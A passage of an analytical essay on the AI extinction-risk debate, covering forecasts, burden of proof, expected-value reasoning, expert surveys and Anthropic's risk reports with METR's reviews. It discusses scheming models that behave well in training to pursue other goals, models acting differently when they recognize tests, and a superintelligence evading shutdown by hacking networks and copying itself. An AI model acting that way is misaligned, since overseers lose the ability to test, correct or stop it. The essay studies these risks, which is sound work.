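In February the group estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The later update put it at 70% to 90%. Some of that rise may come from a change in method, because the group had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one on SWE-bench, where progress had been surprisingly slow. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

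AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025, toward those of forecasters at FutureSearch, who had studied the project's models before publication and expected everything to take longer. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved them earlier, shifting Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One of the FutureSearch forecasters admitted that the scenario had felt farfetched to them, but that a year later many of its predictions looked "scarily close".

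This is a good record for a forecast that many people thought absurd, although its authors graded it themselves. But as of December 2026, the year in the title has not begun, and neither ending has been tested. Revenue and benchmark scores can show that AI is improving roughly on schedule, but they are not evidence that it would try to harm people.

Two of the largest misses were political. China did not pool its projects, and public concern about AI, as measured by the survey the group used, had not risen as predicted. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), also predicted the technology better than society's response to it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who didn't check the date could have taken it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it was eerily accurate about the technology, but they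 say that it was mostly wrong about how society would react, and that Kokotajlo conceded this when he debated one of them on a podcast.

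## Who has to prove what?

Nobody can test the endings of "AI 2027" in advance, so people have to act before either side has proved its case. Until one side does, the side without the burden of proof gets its way. Each side argues that the burden belongs to the other, and both often confuse the proof needed to believe a claim with the proof needed to act on it.

Anyone who makes a claim has the burden of proof for *belief*, whether the claim is "AI will probably kill everyone" or "AI won't kill anyone". People who can't support either should say they don't know. The burden of proof for *action* depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A school principal who receives a bomb threat will usually empty the building without believing that there is a bomb, because an hour outside does so little harm. Criminal courts, by contrast, free some defendants who are probably guilty, because they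 consider it worse to jail an innocent person.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A precaution that costs *C* is worth taking when:

*probability averted × loss > C*

The probability averted is the amount by which the precaution lowers p(doom), not p(doom) itself. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose four people are arguing about a pause in AI development, and all count an existential catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units.

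| | p(doom) without a pause | p(doom) with a pause | Expected loss prevented | Cost of the pause | In favor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 8% | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| Ben | 10% | 8% | 20 | 40 | No |
| Carla | 50% | 50% | 0 | 5 | No |
| Dev | 1% | 0.5% | 5 | 2 | Yes |

Ana and Ben agree about the danger and about how much a pause would help, but they disagree about how much harm it would do. Discussing superintelligence would therefore not bring them closer. Ben might think, as Andreessen wrote in 2023, that slowing AI down will kill people it would have saved. Katja Grace, who considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule, is closer to Ana. Carla is five times as worried as Ana, but she sees no point in a pause because, much like Decker, she expects those who are behind to catch up during it.

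Stopping AI can also be dangerous, because a government strong enough to stop every AI project on Earth might be hard to remove. If Ana came to believe that stopping AI carried a 2% chance of permanent dictatorship, and considered that outcome as bad as extinction, her expected loss from stopping would rise from 5 to 25 and she would change sides.

Tyler Cowen made an argument of this kind on Russ Roberts's show *EconTalk*. According to the episode description, reproduced in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is "far from certain". His point about freedom is stronger, because it would still count if he were persuaded that the risk was 10%. The point about certainty doesn't matter much by itself, since people insure their houses against fires that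 will almost certainly never happen.

### Pascal's mugging

If the loss is large enough, following the rule means giving up almost anything to avoid almost any risk. Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it worth believing in God. In a version that Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a huge reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the mugger will pay, a promise of $100 trillion is worth $100 to him, and he should be willing to give $50 for it.

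Philosophers have suggested capping how much any outcome can count, ignoring probabilities below some threshold, or trusting Pascal's mugger less as his promises grow. All of these have problems. For example, someone who ignored every risk below one in a million would not wear a seat belt on a short drive.

Optimists sometimes accuse pessimists of the same trick. The accusation fails against most pessimists, because they don't think the probability is tiny. In the survey that Alexander cites, about 38% to 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. The accusation works better against pessimists who count everyone who might ever live. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if the future could hold 10 quadrillion lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million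 lives. By that reasoning, almost any project with a faint connection to AI safety looks better than feeding the hungry. An accelerationist who counts the same future lives can just as easily conclude that a week's delay for safety testing would be as bad as killing a huge number of people.

A useful check is to count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. A measure that lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would then save 8 million lives on average, and many precautions would pass this test. A donor who hopes to lower the risk by a trillionth with a $100 gift would save less than a hundredth of a life on average. That might still be decent value, but only if the donor's estimate of the reduction is more than a guess.

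### "Nobody knows, so go ahead"

In his March 2023 essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen wrote that nearly all living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant and no truly radical technological change. He thought that AI was ending that period, that nobody could foresee where it would lead, and that society should go ahead with AI anyway.

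Alexander replied within days and called this the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He wrote that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, but that uncertainty would not be a reason to relax.

The best answer to Alexander is that uncertainty applies to precautions too. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody can foresee what a ban will do either. A ban might leave the technology to China or lead to the police state that Cowen worries about, so it could even make a catastrophe more likely. In that case people might as well stick with what has worked before, which on the whole is technological progress.

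That answer works well against sweeping measures whose side effects are hard to predict, but it is much weaker against small ones. We can see that testing a model before release is more likely to help than hurt without knowing how the century will turn out. The answer also uses "technological progress has worked" as a reference class, and someone truly agnostic about AI would not be entitled to assume that AI belongs in it. Alexander's argument has a similar problem. He suggested that a person who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% probability, but the probability depends on how you divide up the possibilities. "AI kills everyone" gets a half if the only alternative is "it doesn't", and a third if the alternatives are "it makes everyone rich" and "not much happens".

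### Two ways to set an impossible standard

Cowen also asked pessimists that spring for a formal model of how AI would destroy humanity, like those climate scientists have for warming. The request was reasonable, because building a model requires people to write down their assumptions, and others can then find out which ones the conclusion depends on. But he asked only pessimists for one, although no optimist had a formal model showing that people would keep control of a superintelligence. The lack of a model is also not evidence that there is no danger.

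Other optimists say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. As a rule about belief, this follows from Bayes' rule. Someone who thinks a claim is 1% likely needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%, while someone who starts at 20% needs a ratio of only 4. So the optimist first has to show that the claim is extraordinary, and that depends on the reference class. "A new technology will kill everyone" sounds extraordinary, but so does "people will build something far smarter than themselves and control it on the first attempt". The rule is also little help in deciding how to act. If evidence raises someone's estimate of the risk from 1% to 5%, they still think the catastrophe is unlikely, but a precaution that removes a given share of the risk becomes five times as valuable.

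Pessimists shift the burden by demanding proof of safety before anyone may proceed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by Hinton and Bengio, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

A similar rule already requires drug companies to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. The comparison supports the principle, but drug regulators also tell companies which trials to run, whereas the statement leaves open what evidence should persuade scientists and who would decide that they agreed. If the standard is Yampolskiy's, which requires a guarantee of control forever, no developer could ever meet it, and the temporary ban would become permanent. A pessimist may want exactly that, but should then argue for it by weighing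 its drawbacks against the risks, as with any other precaution. An optimist who will accept no evidence of danger short of a catastrophe should likewise argue against precautions on those grounds.

### Is doom a chain of steps, or is safety?

The layout of an argument can shift the burden of proof without anyone noticing. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 as six premises. He gives each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that every premise is true.

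| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI that plans strategically and beats humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
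| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. Multiplying the probabilities of several likely steps can give a low total, which surprises people. Six premises at 0.8 each, for example, give 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. Skeptics who distrust multi-step arguments can therefore accept every step as probable and still reject the conclusion.

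Nate Soares replied in 2022 that this has the structure backwards. He argued that survival requires many things to go right, while a single failure is enough for disaster. Somebody has to solve alignment, the organization that builds the AI has to use it well, and the rest of the world has to be in a state that allows this. If six things must go right and each has a probability of 0.8, humanity's chance of survival is 26% and p(doom) is 74%, compared with a p(doom) of 26% if disaster required six steps of the same probability.

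Both layouts are mathematically valid but easy to misuse. The most common mistake is to treat dependent steps as independent. Suppose you give each of six premises a probability of 0.8 without assuming the others. If they are independent, the probability that all six are true is 0.26. If they all depend on one hidden fact, such as whether alignment is very hard, they could all be true or false together, and the probability would be 0.8. Carlsmith avoids this mistake by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises. A reader who fills in his table quickly may forget the condition and enter numbers that are too low for the later premises, because a world in which the first four are true is already in serious trouble.

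Soares's chain has the same weakness. A world competent enough to solve alignment is probably better at governing AI too, which would put the chance of survival above 26%. Some of his requirements may also substitute for each other, since strict regulation might make up for a careless company. If any one of three independent safeguards is enough and each works half the time, all three fail only one time in eight. His layout also assumes that disaster will happen unless someone prevents it, and much of the argument between the two sides is about whether that is true.

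Carlsmith's total covers only one route to catastrophe. Somebody who thinks there are others, such as terrorists using AI to make a plague, has to add their probabilities. You can also make any conclusion look unlikely by splitting the argument for it into more steps. Twelve steps at 0.8 each multiply to about 7%, and people are usually reluctant to write down 0.99 even for a step that is nearly certain.

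### How many chances to stop it?

The optimists' own version of a long chain is the argument that people will have many opportunities to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it from essays and interviews. It grants that a superintelligence might exist and might have goals that conflict with ours, and lists five checkpoints that a disaster would have to pass:

- People decide to build the superintelligence.
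- They give up control of the resources it needs.
- They automate the whole economy.
- They give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They fail to shut it down when it becomes a threat.

Pinker's advice about the first is simply not to build a "Doomsday Computer". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, and would protect them much as people have reason to protect the plants that make their oxygen. Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, though mostly because of what people might do with it.)

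Swoboda and colleagues think the last four checkpoints are weak because they come after the superintelligence exists. It could make money by trading, hack into military networks instead of waiting for permission, and keep copies of itself in many places. It might become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. They have more hope for the first checkpoint, but it would require people to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate. AI models have already shown abilities that their makers did not predict, and no leading lab joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

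The pessimists' reply is convincing about a true superintelligence, but much of its strength comes from the definition. If "superintelligence" means something that can outwit people at everything, then it can get past any safeguard people design. A pessimist who answers every proposed safeguard this way has made the claim impossible to test. One of these safeguards could still stop an AI system that is merely very good at hacking, and such systems will probably come first.

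The five checkpoints also offer less protection than their number suggests, because most of them depend on people recognizing the danger. If each had an independent 50% chance of stopping a dangerous AI, only one in 32 would get through. But if there is a 50% chance that nobody recognizes the danger, and the checkpoints are useless in that case, at least half of dangerous AIs will pass all five. Australia's government did not hear about the Medicare breach for twelve weeks, which is a discouraging partial answer to Schmidt's question about noticing.

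Pessimists can accept much of this argument. Its conclusion is that people *can* prevent a catastrophe if they make the right decisions, and the 2023 pause letter was an attempt to get them to make one.

### Do most possible goals lead to scheming?

Some pessimists try to meet their burden of proof with a *counting argument*. An AI is *scheming* if it behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. A great many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, because getting through training unchanged helps with nearly all of them. Comparatively few goals would make it behave well because it values good behavior itself. Training rewards good behavior in both cases, so these pessimists conclude that we should expect a schemer unless somebody explains why training would pick out one of the rare good goals. Carlsmith discussed versions of this argument at length, and cautiously,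 in 2023.

In February 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the counting argument would also prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network has to answer yes or no to each of 1,024 possible inputs and has seen the right answers to 1,000 of them. There are 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, ways to answer the other 24, and only one is completely right. If every way were equally likely, the network would almost never find the right one. Real networks often do very well on inputs they have never seen, because training strongly favors some solutions over others.

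Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, replied that counting patterns of answers was a mistake. He would instead count the programs that could produce them and give simpler programs more weight. This method correctly predicts that networks will learn, and he thought the worry about scheming still held under it.

Belrose and Pope were right that merely counting the possible outcomes of training proves nothing, so pessimists can't use a count to make scheming the default. But Hubinger's reply shows why their title claims too much. Once everybody agrees that the likelihood of each outcome matters, someone has to find out whether training favors honest goals or scheming ones. The success of neural networks at ordinary tasks doesn't settle that, because a schemer would also do well at those tasks. Optimists and pessimists both need evidence from real systems, and the companies that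 train those systems have most of it.

### Anthropic tries to show that its models are safe

Anthropic has begun to accept part of this burden. In October 2025, it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. The report put the risk that Anthropic's models would act against human wishes in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR reviewed the work.

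METR was harsher about a later report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The evidence included a survey of how people used the models. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

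Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) made a much more elaborate case. It set out eight claims about misalignment, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supported the last claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the new models, and its tests of them. From two of these arguments, it concluded only that such unnoticed misalignment was "somewhat unlikely".

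The four arguments are much weaker together if one problem could undermine several of them at once. Anthropic lists one such possibility among its limitations, that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If models behaved well only when they recognized a test, Anthropic could have misjudged earlier models as well as the new ones. Anthropic also included a review of the assessment by Claude, which is an odd choice because the assessment is about whether Claude is safe.

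In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

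One can accept the conclusion that the July models were safe and still reject the argument for it. If good alignment had kept them safe, that would be some reason to trust their successors, but if limited capability did, that reassurance weakens with each improvement. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

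The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored their review, although it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. Anthropic also sets the standard it has to meet, and it had changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report.

Whoever fails to meet a burden of proof normally faces consequences. A drug company with an inadequate trial, for example, can't sell the drug. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's latest safety policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin has read the policy correctly, Anthropic must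 argue that its models are safe but doesn't have to stop when the argument falls short.

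## How do the two sides use expertise and reputation?

Few people could check Anthropic's risk report themselves, so most rely on people they trust. Optimists and pessimists therefore put a lot of effort into improving their own experts' reputations and damaging those of other experts.

### When should you defer to an expert?

Relying on experts is usually sensible. Weather forecasters deserve trust because they make a prediction every day and find out the next day whether it was right. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting human extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their survey respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

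Researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave AI less than an even chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, within ten years. OpenAI's model solved one of them, Navier-Stokes, within about three years. Pessimists can fairly say that AI has improved faster than the experts expected, but this doesn't show that it will be dangerous.

People who build AI probably know better than most whether a training method could produce unintended goals. But the pessimist argument also depends on whether rival companies would agree to slow down and whether governments would notice a disaster in time, and people who build AI have no special insight into those questions.

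Specialists in AI risk have thought about all of these questions, but people who find the risk silly seldom make a career of studying it. Similarly, most theologians believe in God, and a poll of theologians wouldn't persuade an atheist. This selection can be strong. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk was around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Selection probably also affects who builds AI, since people who expect it to kill everyone have a good reason not to work on it.

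Experts also defer to each other. In *Facing AI extinction* (*New Scientist*, 2023), a researcher recalls assuming that colleagues must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction. After ten years in the field, the researcher decided the reasons were mostly cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, and most people had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded.

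### Etzioni's 80 fellows

By 2015, both sides were saying that experts agreed with them. In *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), the writer Ramez Naam pointed out that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who had all warned about AI, were not AI researchers. He then quoted AI researchers, including Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Scott Alexander replied in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* with a list of worried researchers, limited to "the most prestigious". Such lists prove very little, because in a field with thousands of professors, someone can compile one for almost any opinion.

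A survey is better, if it asks the right question. Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Etzioni complained that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on such surveys, and ran his own.

He had some reason to be unimpressed by AI at the time. He told Inverse that his institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science test. Thousands of teams entered, and none scored above 60%.

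In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, sent Etzioni's survey to 193 of its fellows. The survey included Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and its only question was when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records their answers.

| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Number of fellows |
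|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

*MIT Technology Review* published the results of Etzioni's survey under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Etzioni treated superintelligence more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him.

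The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had never asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was annoyed that Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. They wrote that the same answers would support the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

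Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's survey, but their own statistic doesn't show how many experts feared an existential catastrophe either. They said that more than half of the highly cited researchers in Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out either "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Somebody who expected mass unemployment but no deaths could have put the whole 15% on "on balance bad".

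Etzioni had also quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He apologized for using the quote but continued to defend his survey as useful data.

### "Researchers say there's a 5% chance"

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and has asked them directly about extinction. It released the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

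| Survey | Respondents | Chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Median 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 1,580 | Over half gave at least 10% |

Alexander reports that 72% of respondents in the 2024 survey also wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. He thinks the figures would probably be higher today. That is plausible, since the answers are two years old, but it is a guess. The 2024 result isn't clear evidence of growing worry, because up to 51% had already put the risk at 10% or more in 2023, depending on the wording of the question.

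Wording matters a great deal in these surveys:

- The general question, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", had a median of 5%. AI Impacts gave other respondents one of two narrower versions, one limited to the next 100 years and the other to humans losing control of AI. One of these had a median of 10%, although a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it.
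- Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Others gave the probability for fixed years. The first method put that point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away.
- The combined forecast for *every task* was 2047. For *every occupation* it was 2116, though an occupation is made up of tasks.

These answers look like numbers people made up on the spot. Even rough answers are enough to disprove the claim that no serious researcher worries about extinction, but they are much less useful for estimating the risk.

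Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* treats the survey answers as an estimate of the risk. But 5% was the median of widely varying answers, and the mean was 16%. The headline also leaves out disempowerment, which the figure covered along with extinction. Grace admits that nobody knows how much of the probability was for literal extinction, and she has seen some evidence that the share was low. An optimist could have written a headline from the same survey saying that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

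### Did worried researchers answer more often?

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took its survey, reported in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024). One reader objected that researchers who weren't worried may not have opened the survey. Grace is a pessimist, which gives critics another reason to check her methods.

Her answer in AI Impacts' *FAQ* is fairly convincing. AI Impacts paid people to take part, and its invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". More importantly, the median was also 5% among respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which can't be explained by activists being eager to be heard.

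A milder bias is still possible, but it would have to be large to change the picture. Suppose half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and that researchers with this view were *k* times as likely to reply as the others. Their true share among everyone contacted would be:

*1 ÷ (1 + k)*

The true share would be a third if they were twice as likely to reply, and a quarter if they were three times as likely. Even a quarter is far more than the "few" in the subtitle of Etzioni's article.

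Other critics object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read them and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some of the questions told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. It is fair to object to those questions, but the three versions of the extinction question ask about future AI without requiring that assumption. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part and regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. His complaint is harder to answer, because respondents who first had to explain how extinction would happen might have given a much lower estimate, or a higher one.

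### The 3% headline

A team at University College London (UCL) got the opposite headline from a larger survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Only 3% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" were about existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, titled her piece *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

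This repeats Etzioni's mistake. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still be more worried about misinformation, which is happening now. Only 4.5% of answers were about bias and 1.3% about the environment, but that doesn't mean researchers are unconcerned about either. Even the most common worry, malicious use, made up only 11% of answers. The team counted fears about "alignment and control" separately, and these made up another 4%.

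Optimists can make a better argument from a different question in the survey. O'Donovan's team asked researchers to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, and 87% thought the benefits were equal or greater, while only 9% thought the risks were greater. That is hard to reconcile with half the field expecting at least a 10% chance of something like extinction. The two surveys reached different people, but I suspect many researchers will give a worrying probability when asked for one and seldom think about it otherwise.

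The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers it analyzed came from about 4% of the people it invited. The team criticizes AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. Tech Brew (2025) quotes its complaint that "the loud voices of a few powerful people", including "self-proclaimed 'experts'", drown out everyone else. Yet the team's own headline also relies on readers being impressed by thousands of experts.

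In a November 2026 survey, more than half of the participating AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Someone could hold that view because they worry about jobs or surveillance, so the result can't be converted into a p(doom).

### Signatures and prizes

An open letter lists the people who agree with it, but nobody knows how many others read it and refused to sign. A letter can also attract more signatures by asking for less. Someone could support the 2015 letter's call for research without expecting any catastrophe, whereas the 2023 pause letter asked for much more.

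The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a single sentence that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no argument or probability. Its force comes from its signatories, who included Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Hassabis. *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* mentions that a former president of Estonia also signed, though her signature is evidence of political support, not of technical danger.

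Signatures on a statement can be useful even when they don't prove that it is true. The Center for AI Safety said its statement was meant to make it easier for people to voice concerns about the most severe risks, which they had found difficult. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support the tools that an international slowdown would need. Worried employees can now see that about a thousand others share their concern, and John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge".

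The signatories' expertise is also more relevant than usual. They say that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and employees of those companies are well placed to know this. They are less able to judge whether governments could enforce a slowdown.

Journalists also use well-known experts to lend weight to a claim. Jacob Coxon was a little-known researcher when he resigned from Anthropic. A day later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, on the "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Readers who would have ignored Coxon might reasonably listen to Christiano, but the two may have formed their opinions from the same arguments.

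The most popular status argument concerns Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, the "godfathers of AI", who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Pessimists point out that Hinton and Bengio are alarmed, while optimists quote LeCun. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio's p(doom) as 20%, Hinton's as 10% to 20% and LeCun's as below 0.01%, so Bengio's estimate is more than 2,000 times LeCun's. Such a large disagreement suggests that winning the prize doesn't show an ability to estimate this risk, and a two-to-one majority among three people is weak evidence.

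### Luddites, deniers and other names

Labels are the quickest way to lower someone's standing. Most combine a checkable factual claim with an insult that discourages people from checking it.

| Label | Used against | Factual claim | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luddite | Pessimists | They oppose useful technology | They are backward |
| Doomer | Pessimists | They think catastrophe is likely | They enjoy gloom |
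| Cult | Pessimists | They obey leaders and punish dissent | They are crazy |
| TESCREAL | Both | Several movements share people and ideas | They are sinister |
| Science fiction | Pessimists | Nothing like this can be built | They are childish |
| Denier | Optimists | They reject an established finding | They are dishonest |
| Shill | Both | Somebody pays them to say it | They have no principles |
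| Cope | Optimists | They believe it because it comforts them | They are weak |

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to people warning of an AI apocalypse. The label "Luddite" fits some campaigners for a permanent ban, but it fits the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* very badly because they build AI for a living.

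The term "doomer" is accurate for Yudkowsky but misleading for someone with a p(doom) of 10%, because that person thinks humanity will probably be fine.

Alexander, Mowshowitz and Irving spent the autumn of 2026 quarreling in public about whether to quit the AI companies. This is evidence against the charge that pessimists are a cult, because you would expect a cult to hide its disagreements. Karpf makes a milder claim, that almost everyone in AI safety belongs to one social circle, which is more plausible and more damaging.

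Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements do overlap, which is a reason to give less weight to agreement among their members. But Gebru and Torres apply the label to both accelerationists and pessimists, so it isn't evidence for either group's view on extinction.

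**Science fiction.** In 2016 the Stanford-based project AI100 began its dismissal of superhuman robots with "Unlike in the movies", a phrase that IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* attacks. A machine's appearance in a film doesn't affect whether anyone can build it. But people who use the phrase sometimes mean that nobody has explained how the disaster would happen, which is van Erven's complaint. Asterisk's *Why Worry?*, written by people who are worried about AI, concedes that critics who use words like "hysteria" often raise sensible concerns.

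The word "denier" implies that AI risk is as well established as human-caused climate change. The surveys show nothing like that. AI safety researchers may have a consensus, but they are partly selected for believing in the risk.

**Shill.** This is an appeal to motive in one word, and it has the same limits as the longer versions.

A commenter on *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* refused to believe that a smart person could reach Etzioni's conclusion without a huge blind spot, and wrote, "It must be motivated cognition." People who reason this way can't learn from an intelligent opponent, because they treat the disagreement itself as proof that the opponent is biased.

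### Effective altruism becomes a political target

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. It grew in the 2010s around causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, and parts of it later turned to AI. Its reputation suffered badly when a court convicted its most famous donor, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

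In September 2026 the Trump administration publicly attacked effective altruism. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks included groups linked to the movement in his "Doomer Industrial Complex".

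The factual part of this is largely true. Effective altruists have helped shape and fund AI safety for years. Scribner cites *Time*'s finding that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had close ties to the movement, though neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as a member. AI Impacts has also taken money from the movement. When one network funds much of a field, agreement within the field is weaker evidence, as with Greenwood's drone bloggers.

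The label "Americanism" shifts the question from whether AI is dangerous to which group a person belongs to, and adds nothing to the argument. It also doesn't explain why researchers who had barely thought about superintelligence gave the same median answer as everyone else in Grace's survey. A person who rejects longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority, may still object to a risk to everyone alive now.

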